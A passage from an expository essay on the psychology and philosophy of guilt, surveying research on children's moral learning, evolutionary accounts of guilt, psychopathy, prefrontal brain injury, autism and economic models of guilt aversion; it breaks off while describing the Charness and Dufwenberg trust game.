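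Experiments can show causes more directly, although they cover only a few minutes of a child's life. In 1969 Ross Parke punished boys with an unpleasantly loud noise when they went for forbidden toys, and gave some of them a reason as well. The boys given a reason touched the toys less when he left them alone, and it no longer mattered much whether the noise had come early or late. This is hard to explain by avoidance learning alone, in which timing should matter. Leon Kuczynski (1983) asked nine- and ten-year-olds to do a boring job without looking at some toys. When he was away, children who had been told about the consequences for him kept to the job better than those told about the consequences for themselves.

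Reasons can change what children do, and reasons about other people can be particularly effective. This falls well short of showing that years of induction produce a guilty conscience. The tone of the explanation may matter too. In 1979 Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues had mothers of toddlers keep records of what happened when their children hurt somebody. The children who most often made amends had mothers who explained the harm with feeling. Calm explanations were not linked to making amends. This favours a mixture of Hoffman's account and Greenspan's, in which Maya learns what she did from her father's words and how much it matters from his face.

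### Whether guilt depends on empathy

For Hoffman and Vaish, guilt depends on the wrongdoer's feeling for the victim. Ramsey and Deem, in *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt*, also connect guilt with empathy, but they ask how guilt could have evolved, given that it leads people to confess, accept punishment and expose themselves to exploitation. One popular answer is that the prospect of guilt stops people from cheating and so makes them better partners. Ramsey and Deem accept that this may be so, but think it doesn't explain why people also feel guilty after they have cheated, when guilt can no longer prevent it.

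Ramsey and Deem explain guilt by its effect on onlookers. When Maya looks miserable about hitting Leo, her father gets upset too, and becomes less angry and more inclined to comfort her. Wrongdoers in early human groups could have benefited in the same way, by showing guilt and being taken back. This would have worked only if other people could already empathise with them, so empathy must have evolved before guilt. Ramsey and Deem add that simple forms of empathy occur in many animals, while guilt may be unique to humans. *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* (Deem and Ramsey, 2016) also notes that children develop guilt no earlier than concern for others. That fits the proposed order, though traits needn't appear in childhood in the order they evolved.

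Kurth, in *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?*, replies that their argument could apply equally well to shame. Much of the evidence that guilt makes people repair harm while shame makes them hide comes from a questionnaire that describes guilt in terms of making amends and shame in terms of avoidance. Studies that don't use it find much more overlap between the two emotions. And if empathetic onlookers were already forgiving people who looked ashamed, it is unclear why a second painful emotion would have evolved to do the same job. Kurth suggests that guilt is a cultural invention that helped people keep cooperating as their communities grew too large for gossip and scolding to work well.

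The research on children doesn't settle which of them is right. Michael Lewis claims to have told guilt and shame apart in children aged three to five. *The Development of Guilt as Repair in Childhood* (Lewis, 2016) describes giving children timed tasks and ringing a bell when they had failed. Some children slumped, which he counted as shame, and some kept trying to finish, which he counted as guilt. Others slumped first and then carried on. But an unfinished task has no victim, and a child may keep working because she wants to see it done. Vaish's experiments involve victims, but they compare guilt with sympathy, not with shame.

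One version of Kurth's alternative, which Kurth takes from Hoffman, treats guilt as a learned modification of an inborn response to other people's distress. On that version, Maya's guilt still depends on her own empathy, even though guilt is not an adaptation. So someone can reject what Ramsey and Deem say about evolution and still agree with Hoffman about childhood. But guilt may not have to develop this way. Lloyd, the library thief who felt guilty without thinking of anyone he had wronged, could have learned his guilt from punishment or from a parent's shocked face.

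### Learning a rule and being moved by it

Maya also has to learn which acts the rules forbid, and nobody gives her a complete list. In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols argues that children work out moral rules from a few examples, using the same kind of statistical inference they use to learn words. A child who hears "dog" three times, each time about a Dalmatian, has some reason to think the word means only Dalmatians, because three Dalmatians in a row would be unlikely if it covered all dogs.

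Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, apply this reasoning, which they call the *size principle*, to morality. Suppose a rule *h* forbids |*h*| kinds of behaviour, and that adults' corrections are a random sample of what it forbids. Then the probability of any particular series of *n* corrections is:

- (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

Suppose Maya's father has told her off for hitting, pushing and biting Leo. A narrow rule might forbid four ways of hurting him. A wide rule might forbid those four and four ways of *letting* him get hurt, such as not warning him about a step. The three corrections have a probability of (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule, and (1/8)³, or 1 in 512, under the wide one. If Maya thought the two rules equally likely to begin with, she should now think the narrow one eight times as likely as the wide one.

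This could explain why people tend to think doing harm is worse than allowing it, without supposing that they are born with that distinction. As May notes in a review of the book, Nichols gives a similar explanation of why people learn rules that protect only their own community, such as a ban on stealing from neighbours but not from strangers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) have since supported this with experiments, concluding that children don't need an inborn tribal bias to acquire such rules. The assumption about random samples is a weak point, since Maya's father may correct her for hitting simply because hitting is easy to notice. Critics who believe in an innate moral grammar also doubt that children hear enough examples to work out more complicated principles, such as when self-defence excuses an injury.

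A child could presumably make all these inferences without caring about the answer, but Nichols denies that people usually work this way. *Rational Rules* argues that a basic way of representing rules automatically motivates people, because they are built to follow rules in general. Children playing a new game often keep to its rules without having learned to feel guilty about breaking them. In the earlier *Sentimental Rules*, Nichols gave rules a smaller part in motivation and attributed much of the force of moral rules to people's emotional response to suffering.

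A recent experiment seems consistent with this. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025) reports that by middle childhood, children can work out from brief exposure how helpful or selfish people are in an unfamiliar setting and behave accordingly, but only in that setting. They almost certainly hadn't had time to develop guilt about the local customs. However, they may just have wanted to fit in, or have seen no point in being generous among selfish people.

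Other experiments suggest that children can know a moral rule years before they are motivated to follow it. Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris (2013) gave stickers to children aged three to eight and let them share with another child. Even the youngest said they should share equally, but children generally didn't do so until they were seven or eight. Younger children correctly predicted that they would keep more for themselves, so they were not simply giving in to temptation at the last moment. Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian (1988) found a similar gap when they told children about a boy who steals another child's sweets. Four-year-olds knew that stealing was wrong, yet about three quarters of them thought the thief would feel good, compared with only about one in ten eight-year-olds.

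Knowing a rule therefore seems to be separate from being strongly moved by it. Nichols could say that the three-year-olds had some motivation to share, but that their liking for stickers outweighed it. That is possible, but then the motivation that comes with a rule is fairly weak, and something else has to strengthen it. A child who predicts that a thief will be happy may also still feel bad when she herself steals. Three-year-olds in Vaish's experiments were troubled by harm they had caused, though many children that age don't expect wrongdoers to be troubled.

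Children can also be moved to act before they know any rule. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that small children comply with norms through ordinary learning from rewards and punishments. A toddler who gives someone a toy gets a hug, much as a toddler who reaches for a toy gets the toy. After enough repetition, she enjoys giving for its own sake. She learns to think in terms of what people must and may do only later, largely from what others say about right and wrong. Heyes believes that children learn guilt, shame and indignation from other people too. Sripada and Stich think instead that humans have an inborn mechanism for acquiring norms. Heyes replies that norms could be universal and appear early without one, because children everywhere face similar problems and have plenty of opportunity to learn.

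Birch (2023), in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, objects that this leaves out the pull of norms. He imagines talking to a colleague who doesn't know that she is about to lose her job. He has every selfish reason to keep quiet, and keeps telling himself to. He expects no reward for speaking, only an unpleasant scene. But the pressure to be honest builds until he feels that he just has to tell her. Habit doesn't seem to explain this either, because people can't switch off a norm as easily as a good tennis player can choose to play badly against a child.

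In her reply, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes (2023) agrees that she said too little about feeling, but she doubts that there is a special feeling of obligation. In Birch's position she would expect to feel only conflict, much as she does when she can't decide whether to change queues in a supermarket. Their views make different predictions about the woman with the wallet. If her unease is only the discomfort of being undecided, it should fade once she has firmly decided to keep the money. If Birch is right, she will still feel uneasy after she has made that decision and left the café.

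## People with little guilt or empathy as test cases

Some people seem never to feel the sort of unease that Birch and Heyes disagree about. If one of them kept the wallet, she would feel no unease while deciding or on the way home. Philosophers have tested their views about such people against three groups: people with psychopathy, people with an injury to one part of the frontal lobes, and autistic people.

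### What each view predicts

Suppose the finder has never felt guilty and isn't upset by other people's distress. The main views make roughly these predictions about her:

| View | Can she judge that keeping the wallet is wrong? | Will the judgement move her? |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | Yes | No, only outside sanctions will |
| Prinz | No, she can only report other people's morality | She has no judgement of her own to move her |
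| Nichols | Partly, because she knows the rule but treats it like etiquette | Weakly |
| Smith | Yes | Yes, if she is rational |
| Harman | Yes | It can, as much as anyone's |
| Greenspan | Yes, in a language that other people's feelings keep going | Not necessarily |

Prinz's prediction applies to a person with little guilt or empathy only if she also lacks anger and similar emotions. Externalists such as Brink need only one real amoralist to make their case, whereas a strict internalist has to explain away every apparent example.

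None of the three groups is an ideal test. Psychopaths lack more than guilt and empathy, and prefrontal injury impairs planning as well as emotion. Autistic people often have trouble working out what others feel, but many feel a lot of guilt.

### Who counts as a psychopath

Researchers usually identify psychopaths with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare developed. A trained rater reads the person's records, normally interviews them as well, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2. Some items describe personality, such as superficial charm, callousness and lack of remorse or guilt. Others describe a way of life, such as impulsiveness, early behaviour problems and a varied criminal record. Most researchers set the threshold at 30 out of 40, though Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, used 26 for offenders in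 the Netherlands.

A man could score 0 for lack of remorse and 0 for callousness and still reach 36. That would be unusual, but it is possible, so someone with the diagnosis may still feel guilt.

The diagnosis also can't show that a lack of remorse makes people behave badly. Psychopaths tend to feel little remorse and commit many crimes, but raters diagnose them partly for these two things, so the two would appear together even if the lack of remorse didn't cause the crimes. A rater may also infer from what a man has done that he feels no remorse.

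Researchers find most of their diagnosed participants in prisons and secure hospitals. People who feel no guilt and still behave well, if they exist as Harman believes, would rarely turn up there. To find out whether remorse keeps people out of trouble, researchers would have to measure it separately from conduct, in people they hadn't selected for either.

The diagnosis is more useful for studying moral *judgement*. The checklist has no item on whether a person can tell right from wrong, so researchers learn something new if they find that psychopaths can or can't do this.

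### Hitting people and talking in class

The best-known test of whether psychopaths can tell right from wrong is the *moral/conventional task*, which psychologists first used with children. A researcher describes several acts, such as hitting another child and talking in class, and asks whether each is wrong, how serious it is and why. The most important question is whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three say talking would then be acceptable but hitting would not.

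The task seems well suited to testing Nichols's prediction, because someone who treated the rule against stealing like a rule of etiquette should think stealing would be fine if somebody in charge permitted it.

James Blair thinks that other people's distress normally teaches children not to hurt them. In 1995, he asked ten psychopathic men and ten other inmates of secure hospitals whether acts such as hitting and talking in class would still be wrong if the teacher allowed them. He expected the psychopaths to say that hitting, like talking in class, would be acceptable with permission. Instead, they tended to say that even talking in class would still be wrong. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair suggested that they wanted to look reformed, and condemned everything because they couldn't tell which rules were moral ones.

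That explanation is possible, but a man who can tell the difference might also condemn everything to be on the safe side. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, therefore changed the task. They told 109 imprisoned offenders in advance that half of the acts they would judge were moral violations and half were conventional, so condemning everything would no longer make them look good. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but scores on some parts of the checklist did, as did intelligence. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

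Their version has its own weakness, because people who know that others have already sorted the acts can do well by guessing how others would sort them. So an internalist could say that the psychopaths were using "wrong" in the philosopher R. M. Hare's inverted-commas sense.

The moral/conventional task may also be a poor measure of moral understanding in anyone. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) asked ordinary adults about an officer who whips a drunken sailor. Many said the whipping was acceptable three hundred years ago, when it was legal and common, but would not be today. The whipping hurts just as much in both cases, so whether people judge a harmful act to be wrong sometimes depends on the rules.

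### Dilemmas and questionnaires

Cima and colleagues instead used moral dilemmas to compare 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. Each man read 21 stories in which somebody could do harm for a greater benefit. The harm was indirect in some stories, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and direct in others, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

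All three groups were less willing to do harm directly, and their answers did not differ significantly. The psychopathic offenders did seem emotionally unusual, because a stressful test raised the hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not in theirs. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care about it.

However, a group of 14 is too small to rule out a moderate difference. Another limitation is that the men answered "Would you do it?", which is a question about conduct, and someone can think an act wrong and still say he would do it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a study of 102 students who answered both this question and whether the act was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do the harmful act, but no more likely to call it acceptable.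 This supports Cima and colleagues' conclusion but makes their own result rather puzzling, because they asked the psychopathic offenders the question on which those offenders should have differed.

Ayob (2012), in *Psychopathy*, argues that normal answers to trolley problems are weak evidence of whether someone can make moral judgements. She thinks psychopaths' inability to apologise sincerely is much better evidence, and that it shows a serious impairment. She seems right about the dilemmas, which have no agreed answers for a psychopath to get wrong. But a psychopath may be unable to apologise sincerely because he doesn't care that he did wrong, which is what externalists would expect.

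Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. Some studies used moral dilemmas and others used tests of moral reasoning, which measure the reasons people find important. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy predicted about 2% of the variation in moral judgement. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. Marshall and colleagues treat the small overall correlation as evidence against a pronounced moral deficit.

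Even the small correlation is hard to interpret. For the dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the unusual answer, so a conscientious utilitarian's answers would have somewhat resembled those expected of a psychopath. Most of the samples were students or members of the public who had completed personality questionnaires about themselves, and a weak relation among them might hide a stronger one among people with extreme scores. The analysis didn't cover the moral/conventional task.

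Marshall and colleagues separately examined studies of which considerations people regard as morally relevant. More psychopathic people gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and somewhat less weight to fairness, purity and authority.

### Stating a rule and appreciating it

In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't *appreciate* them. He takes the word from the law on insanity, which in many places asks whether a defendant could appreciate that an act was wrong rather than merely know that it was forbidden. He thinks that appreciating an act's wrongness involves an automatic negative reaction to it, and that researchers can detect this reaction with priming.

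Cameron, Payne and colleagues (2016), in *Implicit moral evaluations*, developed a priming task for this purpose. Two words appear in quick succession, and the participant has to say at once whether the second one names a wrongful act, ignoring the first. People who have just seen "murder" are more likely to call "baking" wrong by mistake. Cameron and colleagues assume that three things affect the answer:

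- *I* is the probability that the participant judges the second word as instructed.
- *U* is the probability that, if this fails, an automatic reaction to the first word decides the answer.
- *B* is the probability that, if both fail, the participant just answers "wrong".

The chance of calling "baking" wrong after seeing "murder" is then:

- (1 − *I*) × *U* + (1 − *I*) × (1 − *U*) × *B*

Suppose someone follows the instructions 80% of the time and otherwise tends to guess evenly, so that *I* is 0.8 and *B* is 0.5. She makes this mistake 13% of the time if *U* is 0.3, and 10% of the time if she has no automatic reaction to "murder". The method therefore has to detect quite small differences in how often people make this mistake.

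In a study of 235 people, those who reported more psychopathic traits had weaker automatic reactions to wrongful acts, with a correlation of −0.20. Their reactions to words that were unpleasant but not immoral were not clearly weaker. People who were more prone to guilt reacted more strongly to wrongful acts. The correlations are modest. The study also measured personality with a self-report questionnaire, so it doesn't show how diagnosed psychopaths react.

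Sinnott-Armstrong says that he and his collaborators have given similar tasks to prisoners. Those high in psychopathy reacted much less to moral wrongs, or not at all, but reacted normally to other negative things. He gives no figures in this summary. He argues that the results are hard to fake because the reactions take less than a second.

Research on prisoners in England points to a more general problem with the emotional meaning of words. In *They know the words, but not the music*, Blair, Richell and colleagues (2006) asked 24 psychopathic and 20 other men to say whether words were positive or negative. Before each one, another word such as "song" or "bomb" appeared briefly. An emotionally similar first word normally speeds people up, but it had less effect on the psychopathic men. In a parallel task with animals and fruit, a related first word had a similar effect on both groups, so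 the psychopathic men didn't simply have trouble linking related words.

The words in that experiment were good or bad in general, not morally right or wrong. If psychopaths react weakly to "bomb" and "song" too, they may not have a special deficit in *moral* appreciation, as Sinnott-Armstrong thinks. Florez and colleagues (2017) also found no relation between checklist scores and a different implicit test, which measured how closely people associated pictures of immoral acts with negative words. So it isn't yet clear how reliable or how specific to morality the finding is.

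Even a reliable finding would not settle whether psychopaths really judge murder to be wrong. An oncologist who says "cancer" many times a day may stop reacting to the word but still think cancer is just as bad. The finding would show that psychopaths don't make the judgement only if an automatic reaction is part of it, as Prinz assumes. An externalist could accept the same results and say that psychopaths make the judgement without the feeling that usually comes with it.

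Brain scans can't show whether a judgement without guilt is a genuine moral judgement. Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015), in *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, scanned 88 prisoners while they watched people harm or help each other. When the task didn't require moral evaluation, high psychopathy was associated with a weaker response to harm, relative to help, in two brain regions. *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions* reports a result that sounds more favourable to externalism. Manipulative and similar traits were related to how activity in the anterior insula, a region involved in emotion, varied with the guilt people expected to feel, but not to how it varied with how wrong they thought the acts were.

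In *Psychopathy and internalism* (2016), Victor Kumar tries to avoid assuming either internalism or externalism. He treats moral judgement as a natural kind, which scientists can investigate without first settling the philosophical argument. He concludes that psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent. They are therefore not clear counterexamples to internalism, though Kumar thinks internalism can't explain their moral deficits either.

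### Have philosophers made too much of psychopaths?

In 2017 Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths argued that philosophers using this research had relied too heavily on a few of Blair's studies and paid too little attention to conflicting results. It is also easy to treat an average difference between groups as true of every psychopath, even if four in ten men with the diagnosis pass the test.

Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, notes that exactly six psychopaths in Blair's 1995 study failed to distinguish normally between moral and conventional rules. He also cites Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020), who reviewed 25 years of research and concluded that psychopaths appear as capable of moral judgement as other people. Sackris says that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed. That slightly overstates the case, because in one study of young offenders, those high in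 psychopathy drew the distinction less sharply than those with middling scores once the usual rules no longer applied. But the original result is too weak to support a theory of moral judgement.

Sackris also argues that nobody could be "morally colour-blind" in the way people imagine. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If psychopaths have lost only the ability to make moral judgements, some brain system or set of emotions must be devoted to making them.
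2. Research suggests that people use the same general processes for moral judgements as for other judgements.
3. So psychopaths can't have lost only the ability to make moral judgements.

He adds that people rely on their feelings for many kinds of everyday decisions, so if psychopaths had generally weak emotions, they should also have trouble choosing clothes or food.

The first step seems doubtful. Someone with bad knees may have trouble on stairs and hardly any on level ground, although no part of the body is used only for stairs. Similarly, a person could lose something that many judgements rely on but moral judgements rely on more. Blair and his colleagues found some evidence of such a loss in 1997, when they measured how much psychopathic men sweated while looking at pictures. The men responded less than other prisoners to crying faces, but normally to threatening pictures such as a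 shark's open mouth. A man with this pattern could have no trouble deciding what to eat but still miss one of the main reasons not to take another person's food.

Sackris's other points are more damaging. Psychopaths often lie, which makes them hard to study. Samples are small, and different studies have linked the condition to quite different parts of the brain. Results like these are a poor basis for a claim about what "wrong" means.

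### People who lose the feeling as adults

Adults with injuries to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, are a different sort of test case. Unlike psychopaths, they grew up with ordinary feelings and learned moral words normally. The injury can come from a tumour, a stroke or an accident. These patients often keep their intelligence and memory but show little emotion and make poor decisions about work, money and relationships. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues called the condition "acquired sociopathy".

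In 1990 Damasio and his colleagues measured the patients' *skin-conductance responses*, tiny changes in sweating that accompany emotional arousal. Most people respond to pictures of disasters and mutilated bodies. The patients didn't respond when they simply looked at such pictures. They responded to sudden loud noises, so their sweat glands were working. They also responded to the pictures when the researchers asked them to describe what they saw.

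Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that such patients refute internalism. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. According to strict internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
2. The patients make sincere moral judgements. They used moral words competently before their injuries, and they still reason normally about moral problems in interviews.
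3. They often fail to act on these judgements, and they lack the skin-conductance responses that normally accompany motivation.
4. So they make moral judgements without being motivated, and strict internalism is false.

Roskies also thought that the weaker versions of internalism, limited to people who are rational or psychologically normal, are either too vague to test or empty.

Kennett and Fine (2008), in *Internalism and the evidence from psychopaths and "Acquired Sociopaths"*, reply that the patients' test results concern the wrong sort of judgement. In an interview, a patient says what a character in a story ought to do. Internalism is most plausible for what Kennett and Fine call *in situ* judgements, which people make about their own conduct when they have to choose. A man may correctly say that people ought to keep promises, yet fail to think "I ought to leave now" while his daughter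 waits for him outside school. The interviews don't show whether patients make *in situ* judgements.

Kennett and Fine also doubt that the patients have lost moral motivation in particular. The patients manage their own affairs badly too, which looks more like a general failure to act on decisions. Not responding to an upsetting photograph is weak evidence that someone has no motivation to keep a promise.

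Their reply shows that Roskies needed better evidence, but it doesn't show that the patients fail to make *in situ* judgements. A patient who said "I know I ought to go home" and stayed in the bar would be a serious problem for strict internalists, unless they could find that he had some small motivation to leave. Smith would have less trouble with this case, because he could call the patient practically irrational.

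Later research suggests that the patients' moral judgements aren't entirely normal either. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review, reports that the patients answer most moral questions as other people do, but are more willing to approve of seriously harming someone with their own hands to save several others. They also pay less attention to intentions, judging attempted or accidental harm mainly by its outcome. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* points out that in healthy people, a stronger skin-conductance response to a dilemma goes with less willingness to approve of the harm. The patients show no such response before approving of it.

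Daryl Cameron, Justin Reber and colleagues (2018) gave the priming task to people with this injury. These participants had a weaker automatic reaction to moral wrongs than other people did, but their reaction to other unpleasant things was no weaker. They were also less accurate when they deliberately judged which acts were wrong.

So feeling seems to affect some of the judgements themselves, which means Roskies's second premise needs qualifying, but these cases don't refute it. Somebody who would push a man off a bridge to save five people has made a moral judgement that many utilitarians share. The patients also still agree with everyone else about ordinary cases, where most people don't need a strong feeling to know the answer.

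### Injury in childhood

The injury seems to do much more harm when it happens before people have learned morality. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and their colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged in early childhood. One was run over at 15 months, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other at three months. As adults they stole, lied and neglected their own children, and seemed to feel no remorse. Both had grown up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings had no similar problems. On tests of moral reasoning they answered like young children, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, whereas patients injured as adults had done well on the same sort of test.

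Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) later studied eight people who had been injured in childhood or adolescence. These people approved of selfish acts, such as lying on a tax return or killing an annoying boss, more often than other people did. The effect was greatest in those injured before the age of five. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that injuries before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it.

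This contrast fits the idea that children need certain feelings to learn that hurting people is wrong, but that adults who have learned it can still know it with much less feeling. Greenspan's account of moral teaching would lead us to expect the same contrast. The parents of the two injured children presumably said "Don't!" and looked upset as often as other parents, but the children may have lacked the emotional responses that make such lessons work.

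However, the evidence comes from very few people. An early injury can also make it harder for a child to plan, learn from mistakes or make friends, and each of these difficulties could interfere with moral learning. People injured as adults may behave better than those injured as children partly because they already had decades of good habits, rather than because they understand morality better.

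### Conscientious people who find others hard to read

Jeanette Kennett's "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002) uses autism to argue that morality doesn't depend on empathy. Many philosophers had blamed psychopaths' indifference to morality on their lack of empathy. Kennett pointed out that autistic people also have trouble with empathy, perhaps more trouble than psychopaths, who can be very good at working out what others are thinking. Yet many autistic people are conscientious and care a lot about treating others fairly. Kennett concluded that a lack of empathy can't by itself explain what is wrong with psychopaths.

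Kennett drew on autobiographical writing by autistic people such as Temple Grandin, who has described using logic and a mental library of earlier situations to work out how to behave with other people. An autistic person who finds a wallet might not picture the owner patting his pockets, but might reason that the wallet belongs to someone else, that people need their money, and that there would be no good answer if anybody asked why she had kept it. Kennett thought this concern to act for good reasons was central to morality, and that Kant had understood it better than Hume. In her view, psychopaths lack this concern.

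Victoria McGeer (2008) accepts that many autistic people are real moral agents, but thinks Kennett has the wrong explanation, because being able to reason doesn't make anyone care about reasons. McGeer suggests that autistic people often have a strong emotional need for order, which can start as a way of coping with a confusing world. Rules help to meet this need, and someone who has come to love order may be distressed when somebody breaks a rule or treats another person unfairly. McGeer thinks moral concern can grow from several kinds of feeling, including attachment to others, concern with one's place in a social group, and a wish for the world to make sense. Autistic people may rely more than most people on the last of these.

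If McGeer is right, autism counts against the claim that morality needs empathy, but not against Hume's broader claim that it needs some passion. Examples like Grandin seem unlikely to settle this, because Kennett can say that the autistic finder is upset about unfairness because she has recognised a reason, while McGeer can say that she treats it as a reason because unfairness upsets her. Theories that rely on emotion also become harder to test if any strong feeling can count as the required emotion.

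Both philosophers were writing when people generally assumed that autistic people lack empathy. Researchers now distinguish understanding what someone thinks or feels (cognitive empathy) from being affected by what they feel. In 2010 Alice Jones and her colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys. The boys with psychopathic tendencies understood what other people were thinking but reported caring less about the victims of aggression. The autistic boys had more trouble working out what others were thinking, but cared about victims roughly as much as other boys did. Blair had found in 1996 that autistic children distinguished moral from conventional violations, including children who couldn't work out what someone else believed.

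So autistic people are good evidence that someone can be moral without much *cognitive* empathy, but much weaker evidence that someone can be moral without feeling anything about other people's distress.

Some of what researchers took for autism may also have been *alexithymia*, difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. A review by Emma Kinnaird and colleagues (2019) found that about half of autistic people have it, compared with about one in twenty people in the general population. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) scanned autistic and non-autistic adults while someone close to them received a painful stimulus. People with more alexithymia showed a weaker response in the part of the brain associated with empathy for pain. Once the researchers accounted for alexithymia, autism made no difference to this response.

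This result removes much of the support for Kennett's first premise, that autistic people lack empathy. But another experiment supports her conclusion. Rebecca Brewer and colleagues (2015) asked people how acceptable it would be to say various upsetting things to someone, and what emotion each remark would cause. Alexithymia predicted unusual judgements about what was acceptable among non-autistic people, but not among autistic people, who didn't seem to base their moral judgements on emotional information. Some people seem able to reach ordinary moral conclusions while relying less on feeling.

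That route might resemble the reasoning Kennett had in mind, or it might consist of applying learned rules. Participants also judged remarks without having to act on their judgements, so the experiment can't show what would move an autistic person who found the wallet to hand it in. Nothing in this research suggests that she would feel no guilt if she kept it.

### Which predictions survive

The psychopathy research doesn't support Nichols's prediction, at least on the task that seemed to test it best. He could reply that psychopaths' response to suffering is weakened rather than absent, and that this is enough for them to distinguish moral wrongs like hitting from breaches of convention like talking in class. That reply is reasonable, but it means that psychopaths' results no longer support his theory as they once seemed to.

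Psychopaths don't easily refute Prinz's view, because they get angry when other people wrong them and so may have half of the sentiment he thinks a moral judgement requires. If a psychopath resents a man for stealing his watch but feels nothing about stealing one himself, Prinz could say that the psychopath's moral judgement is lopsided rather than empty. Adults with prefrontal injuries are a greater difficulty for Prinz, because they seem to keep most of their moral judgements while losing much, though not all, of the feeling.

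Harman's prediction that people can be good without feeling guilt remains almost untested. Researchers have looked for people who don't feel guilt mainly among prisoners, where they were unlikely to find any who were good. Kennett's conscientious autistic people show that there is more than one way to be good, but they aren't examples of people who never feel guilty. Psychopaths in prison seem to confirm Mill's prediction that only outside sanctions restrain people who don't feel guilt, but raters classified them as psychopaths partly because they had broken rules.

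No group provides externalists with an undisputed amoralist. Strict internalists can question whether the psychopath's judgement is sincere and whether the patient with a prefrontal injury makes the judgement at the moment of choice. But they need a different explanation for each group, and neither explanation has much independent evidence. Externalists can describe both groups more simply, as people who know that something is wrong but are not much moved by it.

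Greenspan's account fits the evidence fairly well. In "Responsible Psychopaths" (2003) she argues that people who can't feel guilt based on empathy may still have a shallow but real grasp of what is wrong. They can learn from other people which acts are forbidden and use this knowledge when they decide what to do. This is consistent with the finding that psychopaths' answers to moral questions are mostly ordinary, while some of their automatic reactions seem weaker. The argument also fits her general internalism. The childhood injuries support her further claim that feeling matters most when people are learning morality, though there are only a handful of such cases.

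"Shallow" is a vague word, and it would be hard to say in advance what result would show that a psychopath's grasp was not shallow. But Greenspan's claim does differ from Sinnott-Armstrong's in its practical consequences. She thinks that a shallow grasp is enough to make psychopaths responsible for what they do, though less responsible than other people, and in a 2016 sequel she puts more weight on whether they can control themselves. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that courts should find them not guilty by reason of insanity, or on some similar ground, and confine them securely for treatment. A psychopath who took the wallet knowing that it belonged to someone else and that taking it was wrong, when he could easily have left it on the bench, would be partly to blame on Greenspan's view but not an appropriate person to blame at all on Sinnott-Armstrong's.

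## Whether foreseen guilt changes what people do

People with psychopathy or a brain injury differ from other people in too many ways to show what guilt does by itself. Another approach is to test whether ordinary people behave better when they expect to feel more guilt. Economists have tried this with games played for money, and psychologists with questionnaires, staged accidents and placebo pills.

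### Guilt in an equation

Economists first needed a definition of guilt that they could put numbers on. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, treat it as the cost of letting somebody down. In a game for two people, a player's utility, which he tries to make as large as he can, is:

- *u* = *m* − *θ* × *G*

Here *m* is the money he gets, and *G* is how many dollars his choice leaves the other player short of what he believes she expected. Shortfalls he couldn't have prevented don't count. The guilt weight *θ* is how much each dollar of shortfall bothers him. Someone with a weight of 0 cares only about his own money, and someone with a weight of 2 would pay up to two dollars to avoid leaving the other player one dollar short.

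Suppose the owner of the lost wallet thinks he has a one in four chance of getting his eighty pounds back, so he expects twenty pounds on average. If the finder knows this and keeps the money, she gains eighty pounds and leaves him twenty pounds short of what he expected. She will return it only if her guilt weight is above 4. If he is three-quarters sure of getting it back, he expects sixty pounds, and any weight above about 1.3 is enough.

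The equation therefore predicts that trusting owners will get their wallets back more often than cynical ones. That may be true, but a cynical owner has just as good a claim to his money. The equation measures how much the finder disappoints the owner, which is only part of what most philosophers mean by guilt.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg also describe people who mind being blamed. In their example, Cleo has two dollars, and Ann and Bob each decide in secret whether to steal from her. If either does, Cleo loses everything and can't tell who took it. A guilt weight between 1 and 2 can stop both from stealing if they mind letting Cleo down. If they mind only being blamed by her, at least one will want to steal, because she can't be sure whom to blame. Dill and Darwall draw a similar distinction between not wanting to be blameworthy and not wanting to be blamed.

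### A game about keeping faith

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested guilt aversion at a Californian university. They put people into anonymous pairs, A and B, who played once:

1. A chooses "Out", and each of them gets $5, or "In", which leaves the decision to B.
2. If B then chooses "Don't Roll", he gets $14 and A gets nothing.
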